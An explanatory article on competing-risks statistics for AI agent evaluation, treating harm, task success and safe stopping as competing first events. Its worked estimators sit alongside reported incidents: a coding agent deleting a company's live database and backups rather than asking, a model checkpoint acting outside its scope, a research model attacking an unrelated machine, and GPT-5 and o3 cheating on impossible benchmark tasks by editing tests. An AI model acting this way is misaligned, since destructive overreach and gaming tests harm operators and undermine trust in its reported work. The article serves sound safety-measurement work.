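# Competing-risks analysis of AI systems: estimating whether harm or success comes first

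## Harm, success and neither as competing first events

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Ordinary survival analysis follows one kind of event, such as death. Competing-risks analysis extends it to cases where several kinds of event are possible and the first to happen rules out the rest. For example, a person who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. The same approach applies to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, often over many steps. An agent working on a task may cause harm, finish the task, or end without doing either, and whichever happens first can prevent us from observing what else would have happened.

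In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. It hit a credential mismatch in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. Notebookcheck reported that it did not stop to ask what to do. It deleted the company's live database and the backups with a single API call, a command from one program to another. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the resulting outage at 30 hours. The founder has since said that the data is back, according to Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

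When the mismatch occurred, the agent could still have found a legitimate way to finish, or stopped and asked. If it had asked, the founder would have answered, the run would have ended there, and nobody reading the log would have had reason to think the agent had been one step away from deleting a database.

### What a success rate and a harm rate leave open

Suppose a team runs an agent on 100 database clean-up tasks and reports two figures. In 70 runs the task was complete at the end, and in 20 runs the agent did some harm along the way. (These numbers are invented.) Very different behavior can produce that same pair of figures:

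| Where the 20 harms fell | Harm first | Success first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| In runs that never completed the task | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Before completion, in runs that went on to finish | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| After completion, in runs that had already finished | 0 | 70 | 30 |

In the middle row, the agent deletes something it shouldn't, continues, and delivers a tidy database that passes the final check. Twenty of its 70 "successes" are runs that a customer would want to know about. In the bottom row, the harm follows completion. An analysis that closes each run at completion will miss this harm, so a team that worries about it should count a task as complete only when the agent has handed back control.

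Medical researchers face the same problem with real totals. Gorfine, Cook and colleagues (2025) reanalyze a colon cancer trial in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*. Of the 929 patients, 468 had a recurrence and 452 died. Those totals alone don't show how many patients died without a recurrence. The individual records show that 414 of the deaths followed a recurrence, so death came first for only 38 patients.

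A pair of end-of-run rates also leaves out timing. In the earlier example of 20 harms in 100 runs, each run might be allowed up to 50 steps. If all the harms fell within the first five steps, lowering the limit to ten would prevent none of them. If they were spread evenly across the 50 steps, a ten-step limit would leave about four, but it would also cut off many completions. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, makes the general point that a rate measured at one limit is not a risk per attempt. A high rate could come from an agent that is dangerous at every step, or from a fairly careful one that had many steps in which to go wrong.

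### One running state and its exits

An *episode* is one run of an AI system on one task, from the request until the run ends or something cuts it off. A *step* is the unit in which the analyst counts exposure within an episode, such as one tool call or one turn of conversation. The analyst has to fix this unit in advance, and the choice affects the measured timing. For example, the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds but was a single API call, so it counts as one step if steps are tool calls. The *step budget* is the largest number of steps an episode may take.

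An episode's possible states can be drawn as four boxes. Every episode starts in the box labeled "running", which has arrows to boxes labeled "harm", "success" and "safe stop". At each step, an episode either stays in "running" or moves to one of the other three boxes. *Multi-state models and competing risks* (Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson, 2017) gives the same diagram as the classic competing-risks picture, with all subjects starting in one place and each making a single move to one of three terminal states. Statisticians call the starting box a transient state and the others absorbing states, because an episode that enters one of them never leaves.

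Bouke applies this picture to AI agents, with exits for authorized completion, safe stopping and "scope escape", an action whose effect falls outside what the operator allowed. Scope escape is narrower than harm in general, since an agent can do plenty of damage with permissions it legitimately holds. If an agent tries something forbidden and a permission check blocks it, the near miss is worth recording, but the episode stays in the running box.

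A *safe stop* means that the system declines, asks for help or gives up before any harm or success. It has to actually stop. Bouke describes an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task during an evaluation, using a command that a misconfiguration had broken, and then tried to give up seven more times. The run went on, and it ended up having an effect outside its scope. By the definitions here that episode is harm first, however willing the model was to quit. (Someone studying the model's dispositions would want to record the attempts to stop as well.)

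An episode's outcome depends on its first terminal event, if it has one. *Harm first* means that this event is a harm, as defined in writing before anyone reads the data. *Success first* means that the agent completes the task with no earlier harm. *Neither* means that the episode ended in a safe stop or was still running at the chosen step limit. The three probabilities add up to one. It is useful to record the two kinds of "neither" separately, because an agent that asks a sensible question at step 4 has little in common with one still struggling at step 50.

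Two quantities describe each competing event, and readers new to the field often confuse them. The *cause-specific hazard* is the chance that the event happens at a given step, among episodes still running. *Competing risks and the clinical community*, a paper for medical readers, describes these hazards as momentary forces pulling a subject out of the initial state. The *cumulative incidence* is the probability that the event has happened first by a given step, with the other events occurring at their actual rates.

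In an example with 100 episodes, 60 have ended by the close of step 10 and 40 are still running. Two of those 40 end in harm at step 11, so the hazard of harm at that step is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The two harms add 2 percentage points to the cumulative incidence of harm, because that is a share of all 100 episodes that began. If the agent had been slower and 80 episodes were still running, the same 5% hazard would have produced four harms. The probability that harm comes first therefore depends on how quickly the agent finishes or gives up, as well as on how dangerous each step is. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002) state in *Competing risks as a multi-state model* that, for any number of causes, the cumulative incidence of one depends on the hazards of all of them.

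### Competing events and censoring

An episode is *censored* when observation ends before any terminal event, for example because the test software crashes at step 12 or the log file ends early. Censoring is easily confused with a competing event because both leave the analyst with an episode in which no harm appears. Donoghoe and Gebski (2017), in *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, explain that a competing event precludes the event of interest or changes its probability, while censoring only prevents us from seeing when that event occurs. If the agent finishes its task at step 12, harm can no longer come first, but if the log ends at step 12, the agent may well have deleted the database at step 13.

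The competing event can be a good one. Reeve and Held (2025), in *Competing Risks Survival Analysis*, give the example of a patient who goes home healthy, after which nobody can observe a hospital-acquired infection in that patient. When an agent completes its task quickly, the run likewise ends before harm can occur.

The safe stop also has a medical counterpart. Drug trials often stop recording side effects when a patient gives up the treatment. When this happens, *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, a study of how trials estimate the risk of side effects, counts the discontinuation as a competing event rather than as loss to follow-up, because it is usually connected with the disease or the therapy. The argument seems at least as strong for agents, since a system that stops to ask for help has very often met something that made continuing look risky.

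Treating competing events as censoring can change an estimate substantially. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, followed 156,245 Danish patients with a first blood clot in a vein and estimated their ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. Nearly half the patients died of other causes during follow-up. Treating those deaths as censoring gave a risk of 30.7%, while treating them as competing events gave 23.5%. The first calculation in effect assumes that the patients who died of other causes would otherwise have had these events at the same rate as the patients who were still alive.

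An episode that runs out of steps can count as "neither" or as censored, depending on the time horizon. Suppose the budget is 50 steps and an episode is still running at step 50. Its outcome within 50 steps is "neither", but its outcome within 100 steps is unknown because observation stopped halfway. Bouke therefore treats an exhausted budget as censoring, provided the test's designers set the limit beforehand and not in response to how the run was going.

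That condition is a special case of a broader requirement that censoring carry no information about what would have happened next (Donoghoe and Gebski call such censoring non-informative). Standard methods need this because they use the episodes still under observation to represent the ones that were cut off. A random server failure probably meets the requirement, but an engineer's decision to stop a run because the agent has started exploring the production credentials does not.

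A harm doesn't physically prevent an agent from finishing its task, as the middle row of the table above assumed. Sørensen and colleagues use the term "semi-competing risks" for pairs of events like this, where one can preclude the other but not the reverse. Cancer researchers often deal with this problem by deciding which events count as terminal. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* counts the return of the disease as terminal even if the patient then responds to a new treatment, because it marks the failure of the original one. An analysis of which event comes first can treat harm the same way, because an agent that deletes live records may still complete its task but can no longer complete it first.

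A first-event analysis loses information about later events. Bouke mentions an Anthropic research model that stopped its attack after identifying the computer it had compromised as unrelated to its challenge. That run counts as a harm, just like one in which the model continued. Distinguishing the two would require a larger diagram, with an added arrow leading out of the harm box.

### Where the method comes from

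The mathematics of competing risks dates to the 1760s, when Daniel Bernoulli studied how life tables would change if nobody died of smallpox, as Marshall and Olkin recount in *Several Types of Failure* (2007). According to Seal's *Multiple decrements or competing risks* (1977), actuaries met a similar problem in the nineteenth century with German railway pensions, since a worker could leave the active rolls by dying or by becoming disabled. They argued bitterly over whether the chance of disability in the absence of death had any meaning. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the name "competing risks" in 1950. In 1978 *The analysis of failure times in the presence of competing risks*, by Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and three co-authors, steered the field toward cause-specific hazards, which analysts can estimate from observed data. The paper also argued that estimating the failure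 rate with some cause removed is not a well-posed problem until someone specifies how the removal would work.

These methods can estimate the probabilities of harm first, success first and neither for an AI agent that is free to finish, stop or do damage, even though each event can prevent the others from being observed. The Aalen-Johansen estimator, a standard tool, can calculate these probabilities from step-by-step records, even when censoring has cut some episodes short. But people also ask how often an agent would have done harm if it had never stopped to ask for help, which is a question about a hypothetical world with one event removed. Andersen and colleagues hold that answering it with data from a population in which every cause is operating requires further assumptions, and that the data cannot be used to verify them.

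## Estimating each probability from step-by-step records

The Aalen-Johansen estimator requires only two facts about each episode: the last step observed and what happened there (harm, success, a safe stop, or a log that ended too soon to tell). The analyst then calculates the probabilities from these records by counting and multiplying.

### From hazards to probabilities

At each step, a running episode can end in harm, success or a safe stop, with cause-specific hazards e, s and g respectively. (Bouke uses the same letters, but e stands for the narrower event of scope escape.) For example, e(3) is the chance that an episode still running at the start of step 3 ends in harm at that step. Such an episode can end in only one way, so its chance of continuing past step 3 is 1 − e(3) − s(3) − g(3).

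To be running after step t, an episode has to get through every step up to and including t. The probability of that, S(t), is a product:

S(t) = [1 − e(1) − s(1) − g(1)] × [1 − e(2) − s(2) − g(2)] × … × [1 − e(t) − s(t) − g(t)]

Every episode is running before the first step, so S(0) = 1.

For harm to come first at exactly step t, the episode must still be running after step t − 1 and must then end in harm. The probability of both is S(t − 1) × e(t). Adding these up over the steps gives the cumulative incidence of harm:

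F(t) = S(0) × e(1) + S(1) × e(2) + … + S(t − 1) × e(t)

Replacing e with s or g gives the cumulative incidence of success or of safe stops. The S terms are the same in all three sums, and the hazards of success and stopping affect the probability of harm only through these terms. The share of episodes that leaves the running state at each step is divided among the three exits, so the three cumulative incidences and S(t) must add up to 1 at every step, which gives a simple way to check the analysis code for bugs.

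The derivation uses only the rule for the probability of one event followed by another. The hazards can vary from step to step, and harm and success don't have to be independent. If the hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to a short formula. Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, give the same formula for the length of hospital stays, allowing any number of ways for a stay to end and hazards that depend on the patient. Bouke applies the formula to agents and notes that nothing in it is new.

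When time is counted in steps, two events can fall in the same step, an ambiguity that continuous time mostly avoids. Suppose an agent runs a single script that completes its assigned clean-up and also drops a table of live customer records. Neither harm nor success came first. Meir and Gorfine mention the textbook solution of treating simultaneous events as a separate type, which here would mean a fourth exit. Counting such a step as harm is simpler and more cautious. Either rule works if the analyst writes it down before reading the data.

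### Replacing the hazards with counts

The analyst estimates the hazard of harm at each step by dividing the number of harms at that step by the number of episodes *at risk*, meaning those still running and under observation when the step begins. The hazards of success and of safe stops are estimated the same way, with the same denominator. Putting these fractions into the two formulas above gives the Aalen-Johansen estimates.

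*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes the calculation for clinicians in two steps. First, the analyst combines all the endings and calculates the share of subjects who have passed each time point without any of them. Then the analyst takes one kind of ending, multiplies its hazard at each time by the share of subjects who had reached that time without any ending, and adds up the results.

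*Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives a real example of such a calculation, using records of 329 men with HIV in Amsterdam. The competing events are a diagnosis of AIDS and the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. The first AIDS diagnosis came 1.44 years after infection, when 309 men were at risk, so the estimated hazard at that moment is 1/309, or 0.32%. An estimated 97.23% of the men had experienced neither event before then. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.31%, the amount this diagnosis adds to the cumulative incidence of AIDS.

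The estimator is named after Aalen and Johansen, who described it in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (1978). They divide time into slices so thin that at most one subject changes state in each, estimate the transition probabilities within each slice from the subjects then under observation, and multiply the resulting transition matrices together. This handles subjects who drop out of observation along the way, which make it hard to use the simple fraction of subjects who started in one state and ended in another. The method works for any diagram of states and transitions, and it doesn't assume a shape for the curve. Aalen had already proposed the version for a single transient state in 1973, and that version covers the diagram for agents, which has one running state and three exits.

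### A worked example

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 episodes and follows them for four steps (real episodes are usually much longer). After step 2, 450 episodes are still running, but the logs for 150 of them end there, so the lab never learns how those 150 turned out.

| Step | At risk | Successes | Harms | Safe stops | Hazard of harm | Running before the step | Added to harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
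| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 1% | 100% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 750 | 225 | 15 | 60 | 2% | 75% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 12 | 48 | 4% | 45% | 1.80% |
| 4 | 150 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 6% | 22.5% | 1.35% |

At step 1, 10 of the 1,000 episodes end in harm, so the hazard of harm is 1%. Every episode was running before this step, so the full 1% counts toward the total probability of harm. In all, 250 episodes end at step 1, leaving 75% running.

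At step 2, 15 of the 750 episodes still running end in harm, a hazard of 2%. Since 75% of episodes got this far, this adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimated probability that harm comes first. In total, 300 of the 750 end at this step, so the share still running falls to 75% × 60%, or 45%.

The missing logs first matter at step 3. Only 300 episodes are at risk, and 12 of them end in harm, so the hazard is 4%. The analyst multiplies this by 45%, the share of all episodes that got through step 2, rather than by the 30% whose logs continue. This gives 1.8%, or 18 harms per 1,000 episodes, although the lab saw only 12. The analyst uses the same method for step 4.

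Repeating the sums for success and safe stops gives the full set of estimates:

| By the end of step | Success first | Harm first | Safe stop | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 4.3% | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 5.65% | 20.35% | 13.5% |

Each row adds up to 100%. With a limit of four steps, the probability of neither harm nor success is 20.35% plus 13.5%, or 33.85%.

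Weighting the episodes also gives 5.65%. After step 2, 300 observed episodes represent 450, so each one counts as 1.5. The total harms are then 10 + 15 + (12 × 1.5) + (9 × 1.5) = 56.5 per 1,000.

The order of events within a step matters here too. In the example, the 150 lost logs end after step 2, so those episodes count among the 750 at risk in that step. This follows Meir and Gorfine's convention for time grouped into intervals, which places events before censoring. If the analyst had removed the 150 episodes before step 2, only 600 would have been at risk in that step. The estimated probability of success by step 4 would have risen from 60.5% to 63.1%, and that of harm would have fallen from 5.65% to 5.5%. The choice would barely change the estimates if there were a hundred short steps and a few lost logs, instead of four steps and 150 lost logs.

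*Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* shows that, with complete follow-up, the Aalen-Johansen estimate for an event equals the number of subjects who had that event first divided by the number who started. A team with full records of every episode up to the step budget can therefore estimate each probability by counting. The estimator becomes useful when logs break off or episodes have different budgets. Suppose a lab gives half its episodes 50 steps and the other half 100. All the episodes contribute to the hazard estimates for the first 50 steps, only those with the longer budget contribute to the rest, and the lab gets a single curve out to step 100. This works only if the lab did not give the longer budget to the harder tasks.

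### What the estimate assumes about missing logs

The Aalen-Johansen estimate requires that censoring be unrelated to what would have happened next. In the example, 21 of the 300 episodes whose logs continued past step 2 ended in harm by step 4, which is 7%. The estimate therefore in effect applies the same 7% to the 150 censored episodes, adding 10.5 harms to the 46 that the lab observed.

The data can't confirm that 7%. The true figure for these 1,000 episodes could be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of the 150 went on to do harm, to 19.6%, if all of them did. This range is wide because the lab lost track of 15% of its episodes. If the unseen episodes were three times as likely to end in harm as the ones the lab could follow, the figure would be 7.75%. The problem is much smaller in Meir and Gorfine's data on 25,170 admissions to intensive care, where 69.0% of the patients went home, 21.4%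 moved to another facility and 6.1% died in the hospital. They treat the 1.0% who left against medical advice as censored. Those patients may well differ from the ones who stayed, but there are so few of them that this can shift any of the probabilities by at most one percentage point.

When the lost share is larger, the analyst has to find out why the logs ended. Putter and colleagues regard censoring at the planned end of a study as generally safe, but are more wary of censoring when people leave partway. If healthy participants quit because they see no need for further visits, the estimate relies on the sicker ones who remain, and the estimated risk is too high. If people leave because they are too ill to attend, it is too low. The second pattern seems more worrying for agents, because an agent that fills a disk or brings down a server may also destroy the record of having done so. The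 episode then enters the analysis as an ordinary lost log.

Aalen and Johansen's version of the condition sounds less strict, because it lets censoring depend in almost any way on what the observer has already seen, and on outside chance. For example, a lab that runs its episodes side by side could stop all of them at whichever step brings the total to 50 harms, and the estimates up to that step would still be sound in large samples. But their model also assumes that all subjects in the same state at the same time have the same hazards, so a subject's past doesn't help predict its future. An agent episode's past does help predict its future, so an engineer who stops the runs that look dangerous biases the estimate. The stopped runs are represented by calmer runs at the same step, which makes the estimated risk of harm too low.

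### Counting harms over all episodes

The simplest shortcut is to divide the number of observed harms by the number of episodes started. In the example, that is 46 out of 1,000, or 4.6%. This treats all 150 episodes with missing logs as harmless through step 4, so it gives the lowest figure the data allow. The same method also understates the probability of success, giving 54.5% instead of 60.5%.

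Dropping the 150 episodes from the analysis doesn't fix this. The estimate for harm becomes 46 out of 850, or 5.4%, which happens to be close to the right answer, but the estimate for success becomes 64.1%, which is too high. The dropped episodes all lasted at least two steps, so removing them leaves too large a share of episodes that ended early, and in this example those are mostly successes.

### The Kaplan-Meier error

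A more sophisticated mistake, applying the Kaplan-Meier estimator to harm, produces a larger error in the opposite direction. This estimator, which dates from 1958, is the usual tool for data with one kind of event and some censoring. It multiplies together the probabilities of getting through each step without the event, then subtracts the product from one to estimate the probability that the event has happened. To use it for harm, an analyst has to treat every episode without a harm as censored, which gives a completed task the same code as a broken log.

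On the example data this gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94), or 12.4%. That is more than twice the Aalen-Johansen estimate, and the hazards in the two calculations are identical. The difference lies in the share of episodes that each hazard multiplies:

| Step | Hazard of harm | Share exposed, Aalen-Johansen | Harm added | Share exposed, Kaplan-Meier | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.00% | 100% | 1.00% |
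| 2 | 2% | 75% | 1.50% | 99% | 1.98% |
| 3 | 4% | 45% | 1.80% | 97.0% | 3.88% |
| 4 | 6% | 22.5% | 1.35% | 93.1% | 5.59% |
| Total | | | 5.65% | | 12.4% |

The two methods agree at step 1, where 10 episodes end in harm, 200 in success and 40 in a safe stop. They differ at step 2, when only 750 episodes are still running but the Kaplan-Meier calculation applies the 2% hazard to all 990 that have not ended in harm. The other 240 have already succeeded or stopped safely. Because the analyst coded them as censored, the calculation gives them the same hazard as the running episodes, as it would for episodes with missing logs. This adds 4.8 harms that could not have occurred.

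The excess then grows. At step 4, the Kaplan-Meier calculation applies the 6% hazard to about 931 episodes per 1,000, although only 225 are still running. The other 706 have already ended, but they account for about 42 of the 56 harms that the calculation adds at this step. The error is especially large because the hazard of harm happens to be highest at step 4, when the fewest episodes are still running.

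Putter and colleagues attribute the bias to the method treating competing events as censoring, so that subjects who can never have the event are handled as though they still could.

Repeating the calculation for the other exits makes the error clear. On the same data, Kaplan-Meier gives 68.6% for success and 36.2% for safe stops. With the 12.4% for harm, the total is 117%, but it should be below 100% because some episodes are still running.

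Totals like this occur in real research. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* follows patients who can die on the treatment, transfer to another form of dialysis or receive a kidney transplant. The five-year Kaplan-Meier estimates for these outcomes are 50%, 59% and 39%, which add up to 148%. The competing-risks estimates are 30%, 32% and 26%, which add up to 100% when combined with the 12% of patients who remain alive on the treatment. Plain counting gives 27.9%, 28.4% and 23.8%, all somewhat too low because some patients' follow-up ended early.

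The size of the error depends on how much competition there is, so it can distort comparisons as well as single estimates. The Danish study by Sørensen and colleagues compared blood clot patients with people from the general population matched by age and sex. Only about 30% of the comparison group died of non-cardiovascular causes during follow-up, so Kaplan-Meier inflated their ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event from 20.2% to 23.2%, a smaller increase than for the patients. As a result, Kaplan-Meier put the patients' excess risk at 7.5 percentage points, when it was really 3.3.

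Someone comparing two AI agents could be misled in the same way. If one finishes its tasks much faster than the other but both have the same hazard of harm at every step, their Kaplan-Meier figures will be identical, even though the faster agent does harm first less often.

Errors of this kind are common in published research. *Competing risks and the clinical community* reviewed 50 studies from high-impact clinical journals, all in populations where competing risks could arise, and found problems with how 70% of them handled those risks. As a rule of thumb, *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events are at least as numerous as the event of interest, or when they make up more than 10%. The worked example has 714 successes and safe stops against 46 harms. Almost any agent good enough to deploy will easily pass both thresholds,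 since most of its episodes end in something other than harm. Researchers also use Kaplan-Meier on AI agents. Bouke found two studies that fit Kaplan-Meier curves to tens of thousands of agent runs, and both studies followed a single kind of event.

### The question that Kaplan-Meier would answer

The 12.4% estimates a different quantity, the share of episodes that would have ended in harm by step 4 if no episode could finish or stop. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan-Meier figure as the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before", and defends reporting it with that interpretation.

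Reading the figure that way assumes that if the episodes that finished or stopped had been forced to continue, they would have faced the same hazard of harm at each later step as the episodes that did continue. Putter and colleagues doubt that such assumptions usually hold in medicine, because a shared biological mechanism tends to drive both events, so changing one would change the other.

For agents, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Tasks that an agent finishes at step 1 are probably easy ones on which even a longer run would have been fairly safe. If so, 12.4% is too high even for the hypothetical world. But an agent that stopped to ask for help may have been facing a risky choice. If making it continue would have caused harm more often than in the average running episode, 12.4% is too low. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, and the logs contain no steps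 from after an episode has ended.

### Standard errors and bootstrap intervals

The estimate of 5.65% is fairly uncertain because it is based on 46 observed harms. Formulas for its standard error combine the uncertainty in the hazard of harm at each step with the uncertainty in how many episodes reached that step. SAS's *The LIFETEST Procedure*, a statistics program's manual, gives two such formulas. The one based on the delta method, a standard approximation for functions of several estimates, gives a standard error of 0.82 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 7.3%. The program's default formula gives 0.81 points. If all 1,000 logs had been complete, the same estimate would have had a standard error of 0.73 points. Symmetric intervals like this one become unreliable when there are only a few harms, as there often are in live use.

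The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without variance formulas. The analyst draws 1,000 episodes at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, and recalculates the cumulative incidence. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should take a whole episode, not a single step. If the lab ran the same task several times, the analyst should draw whole tasks with all their runs, because runs of one task tend to end alike and contain less information than the same number of runs on different tasks.

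Some software assumes that time is continuous and that no two events coincide, but in a step-by-step record hundreds of episodes can end at the same step. Ties don't affect the Aalen-Johansen estimates, because Putter and colleagues' formulas allow for them. Intervals and regression models need more care. *A Discontinuity Adjustment* (2017) adapts one version of the bootstrap, which reweights the observed events at random, to handle tied event times. Meir and Gorfine cite a case in which 95% intervals from a continuous-time model applied to discrete data contained the true cumulative incidence only 66% of the time. Finer time steps may not help, because in their own simulations the standard continuous-time approach still gave biased baseline hazards with 5,000 subjects and 50 time points.

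## How speed, stopping and step budgets change the harm rate

In the worked example, the hazard of harm rose from 1% to 6% over four steps. If the hazards are instead constant across steps, the calculation reduces to one short formula, which makes it easier to see how an agent's speed, readiness to stop and step budget affect the probability that harm comes first. Real agents may not have constant hazards, so the formula is better for understanding these effects than for forecasting.

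### The constant-hazard formula

Let e, s and g be the hazards of harm, success and safe stops, now the same at every step, and let h = e + s + g be the chance that a running episode ends at any given step. The probability that an episode is still running after t steps is then (1 − h)^t, and the cumulative incidence of harm by step K is

F(K) = e × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^(K − 1)]

The terms in brackets are a geometric series, which adds up to [1 − (1 − h)^K] / h. This gives

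F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Bouke gives the same formula. The part in brackets is now the share of episodes that have ended by step K, and e/h is the share of those that ended in harm. As the budget grows, almost every episode ends, and F(K) approaches e/h.

The sum in the first version is the average number of steps in an episode, so the probability that harm comes first equals the hazard of harm per step times that average. If an agent has a 1% hazard of harm per step and its episodes last six steps on average, harm comes first in about 6% of episodes.

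Suppose the task is impossible, so s = 0. An agent that never stops will eventually do harm in every episode, however small e is. If e is 1% per step, the agent will have done harm in 63% of episodes by step 100. If the same agent also has a 5% chance of stopping safely at each step, it will do harm in at most 1/6 of episodes, or 16.7%.

### Finishing sooner

The table compares four invented agents with a budget of ten steps.

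| Agent | e | s | g | Harm first | Success first | Safe stop | Still running | Harm first, no step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 10% | 0 | 6.3% | 62.6% | 0 | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| Faster | 1% | 30% | 0 | 3.1% | 94.4% | 0 | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Less dangerous | 0.5% | 10% | 0 | 3.2% | 63.8% | 0 | 33.0% | 4.8% |
| Stops more | 1% | 10% | 10% | 4.3% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

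Harm comes before success half as often for the faster agent as for the baseline, although each step is equally dangerous. The faster agent's episodes last 3.1 steps on average instead of 6.3, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Halving the danger of each step gives almost the same harm rate as tripling the speed, so you can't tell from the harm rate alone which improvement was made. Gorfine and Nevo (2026) explain in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* that a medical treatment can likewise change the cumulative incidence of an event by changing only the hazard of a competing event.

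Whether the faster agent is really safer depends on what the operator does with the time it saves. For a fixed list of 1,000 tasks, it does about 31 harms instead of 63, which is a real benefit. But if the operator keeps it busy with new tasks, 10,000 steps of work will produce about 100 harms with either agent. (The faster one will have completed about 3,000 tasks by then, and the baseline about 1,000.)

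The benefit also disappears if the agent slows down. On harder tasks, where the faster agent might complete only 10% of its running episodes per step, its harm rate would return to 6.3% without any change in how it behaves at each step. Gorfine and Nevo list differences in the hazards of competing events among the reasons results from one population may not carry over to another. For the same reason, an agent's harm rate on short benchmark tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

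Bouke shows that the ratio of s to e, the number of successes per harm, is not enough to determine the probability of harm within a step budget. If e and s are both 1%, the probability of harm first within ten steps is 9.1% (Bouke prints 9.2%, a small error). If both are 10%, it is 44.6%. The ratio is one to one in both cases, but the second agent's episodes end much sooner, so more of them have ended in harm by step 10. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report h or the budget.

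The last row of the table adds safe stops at random. These lower both the harm rate and the success rate by about a third, because a random stop is as likely to interrupt an episode heading for success as one heading for harm. With constant hazards, the ratio of successes to harms is always s/e, here ten, regardless of how often the agent stops. To improve this ratio, an agent has to stop more often in episodes that would otherwise end in harm than in those that would end in success.

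### The largest acceptable budget

Suppose an operator will tolerate a probability of harm first of at most ε. Requiring F(K) ≤ ε and rearranging gives

(1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − εh/e

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − h), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

The largest acceptable budget is the right-hand side, rounded down. For the baseline agent and a tolerance of 5%, εh/e is 0.55 and ln(0.45) / ln(0.89) is 6.85, so the operator can allow six steps. The probability that harm comes first is 4.6% after six steps and 5.1% after seven.

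If the tolerance ε is at least e/h, the number of steps needs no limit, because the harm rate never exceeds ε. This holds for the faster agent, which does harm first in 3.2% of episodes even if it can run forever.

A longer budget can never reduce the probability that harm comes first, whatever the hazards, so the calculation gives a maximum budget, not an ideal one. A short budget also lowers the baseline agent's completion rate, from 90.9% with no limit to 45.7% with six steps. The ratio of successes to harms stays at ten to one, as it does with random stops.

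The largest acceptable budget is sensitive to errors in e, the hazard of harm, which evaluations often have to estimate from few harms. If the true hazard is 1.5% instead of 1%, the largest acceptable budget falls from six steps to three.

A bigger problem is that the agent may behave differently when its budget changes. Suppose the operator imposes the six-step limit and tells the agent about it. The agent hurries and skips a few checks, which doubles its hazard of harm to 2%. The probability of harm coming before success within six steps is then 8.9%, well over the tolerance and higher than the 6.3% it had with ten steps. Bouke notes that estimates from an evaluation remain valid for the budget it used, but applying them to another budget requires a model of how the hazards change with the budget. Bouke therefore wants evaluations to state whether the agent knew its budget.

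If the agent cannot know or guess its limit, the first six steps of a 50-step run should look like a six-step run. The operator can then read the harm rate for a six-step budget from the Aalen-Johansen curve at step 6, without using the formula or assuming constant hazards. Going from a short budget to a longer one is harder, because there are no data on the later steps.

### Adding a way to stop

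Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested how models behave when given a new way out of an impossible task. They used a language model to alter the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software, so that the tests contradicted the task description. In one version, Conflicting-SWEbench, the tests for each of 349 tasks require two incompatible results. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them.

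OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks, and its o3 model on 49%. The researchers then told the models that if they found an error in a task, they should submit a set phrase, which flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

If cheating counts as the harm, the flag is a safe stop. The models did not have this option in the original setup. They were already instructed to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but they had to continue for a fixed number of turns.

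The drop from 54% to 9% has two possible explanations. GPT-5 might have been as inclined to cheat as before, but flagged most tasks before it got around to cheating. Or the new instruction might have made it less inclined to cheat at any point. The constant-hazard formula shows how far apart these explanations can be while fitting the same totals. The benchmark allows up to ten submissions per run, and a 54% cheating rate over ten submissions corresponds to a hazard of 7.5% per submission. Two very different changes would bring the total down to 9%:

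| | Hazard of cheating per submission | Hazard of flagging per submission | Cheated within ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 7.5% | 0 | 54% |
| Flagging comes first | 7.5% | 76% | 9% |
| Less inclined to cheat | 0.9% | 0 | 9% |

Many other mixtures would fit as well. A high rate of flagging is plausible, since the models could read the tests and the contradiction was easy to see. But the flag changed both the wording and the exits, and other results from the same benchmark show that wording alone can have a large effect. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 looser instructions without changing its exits, its cheating rate rose from 54% to 66%. On a set of simpler coding tasks, the rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the wording.

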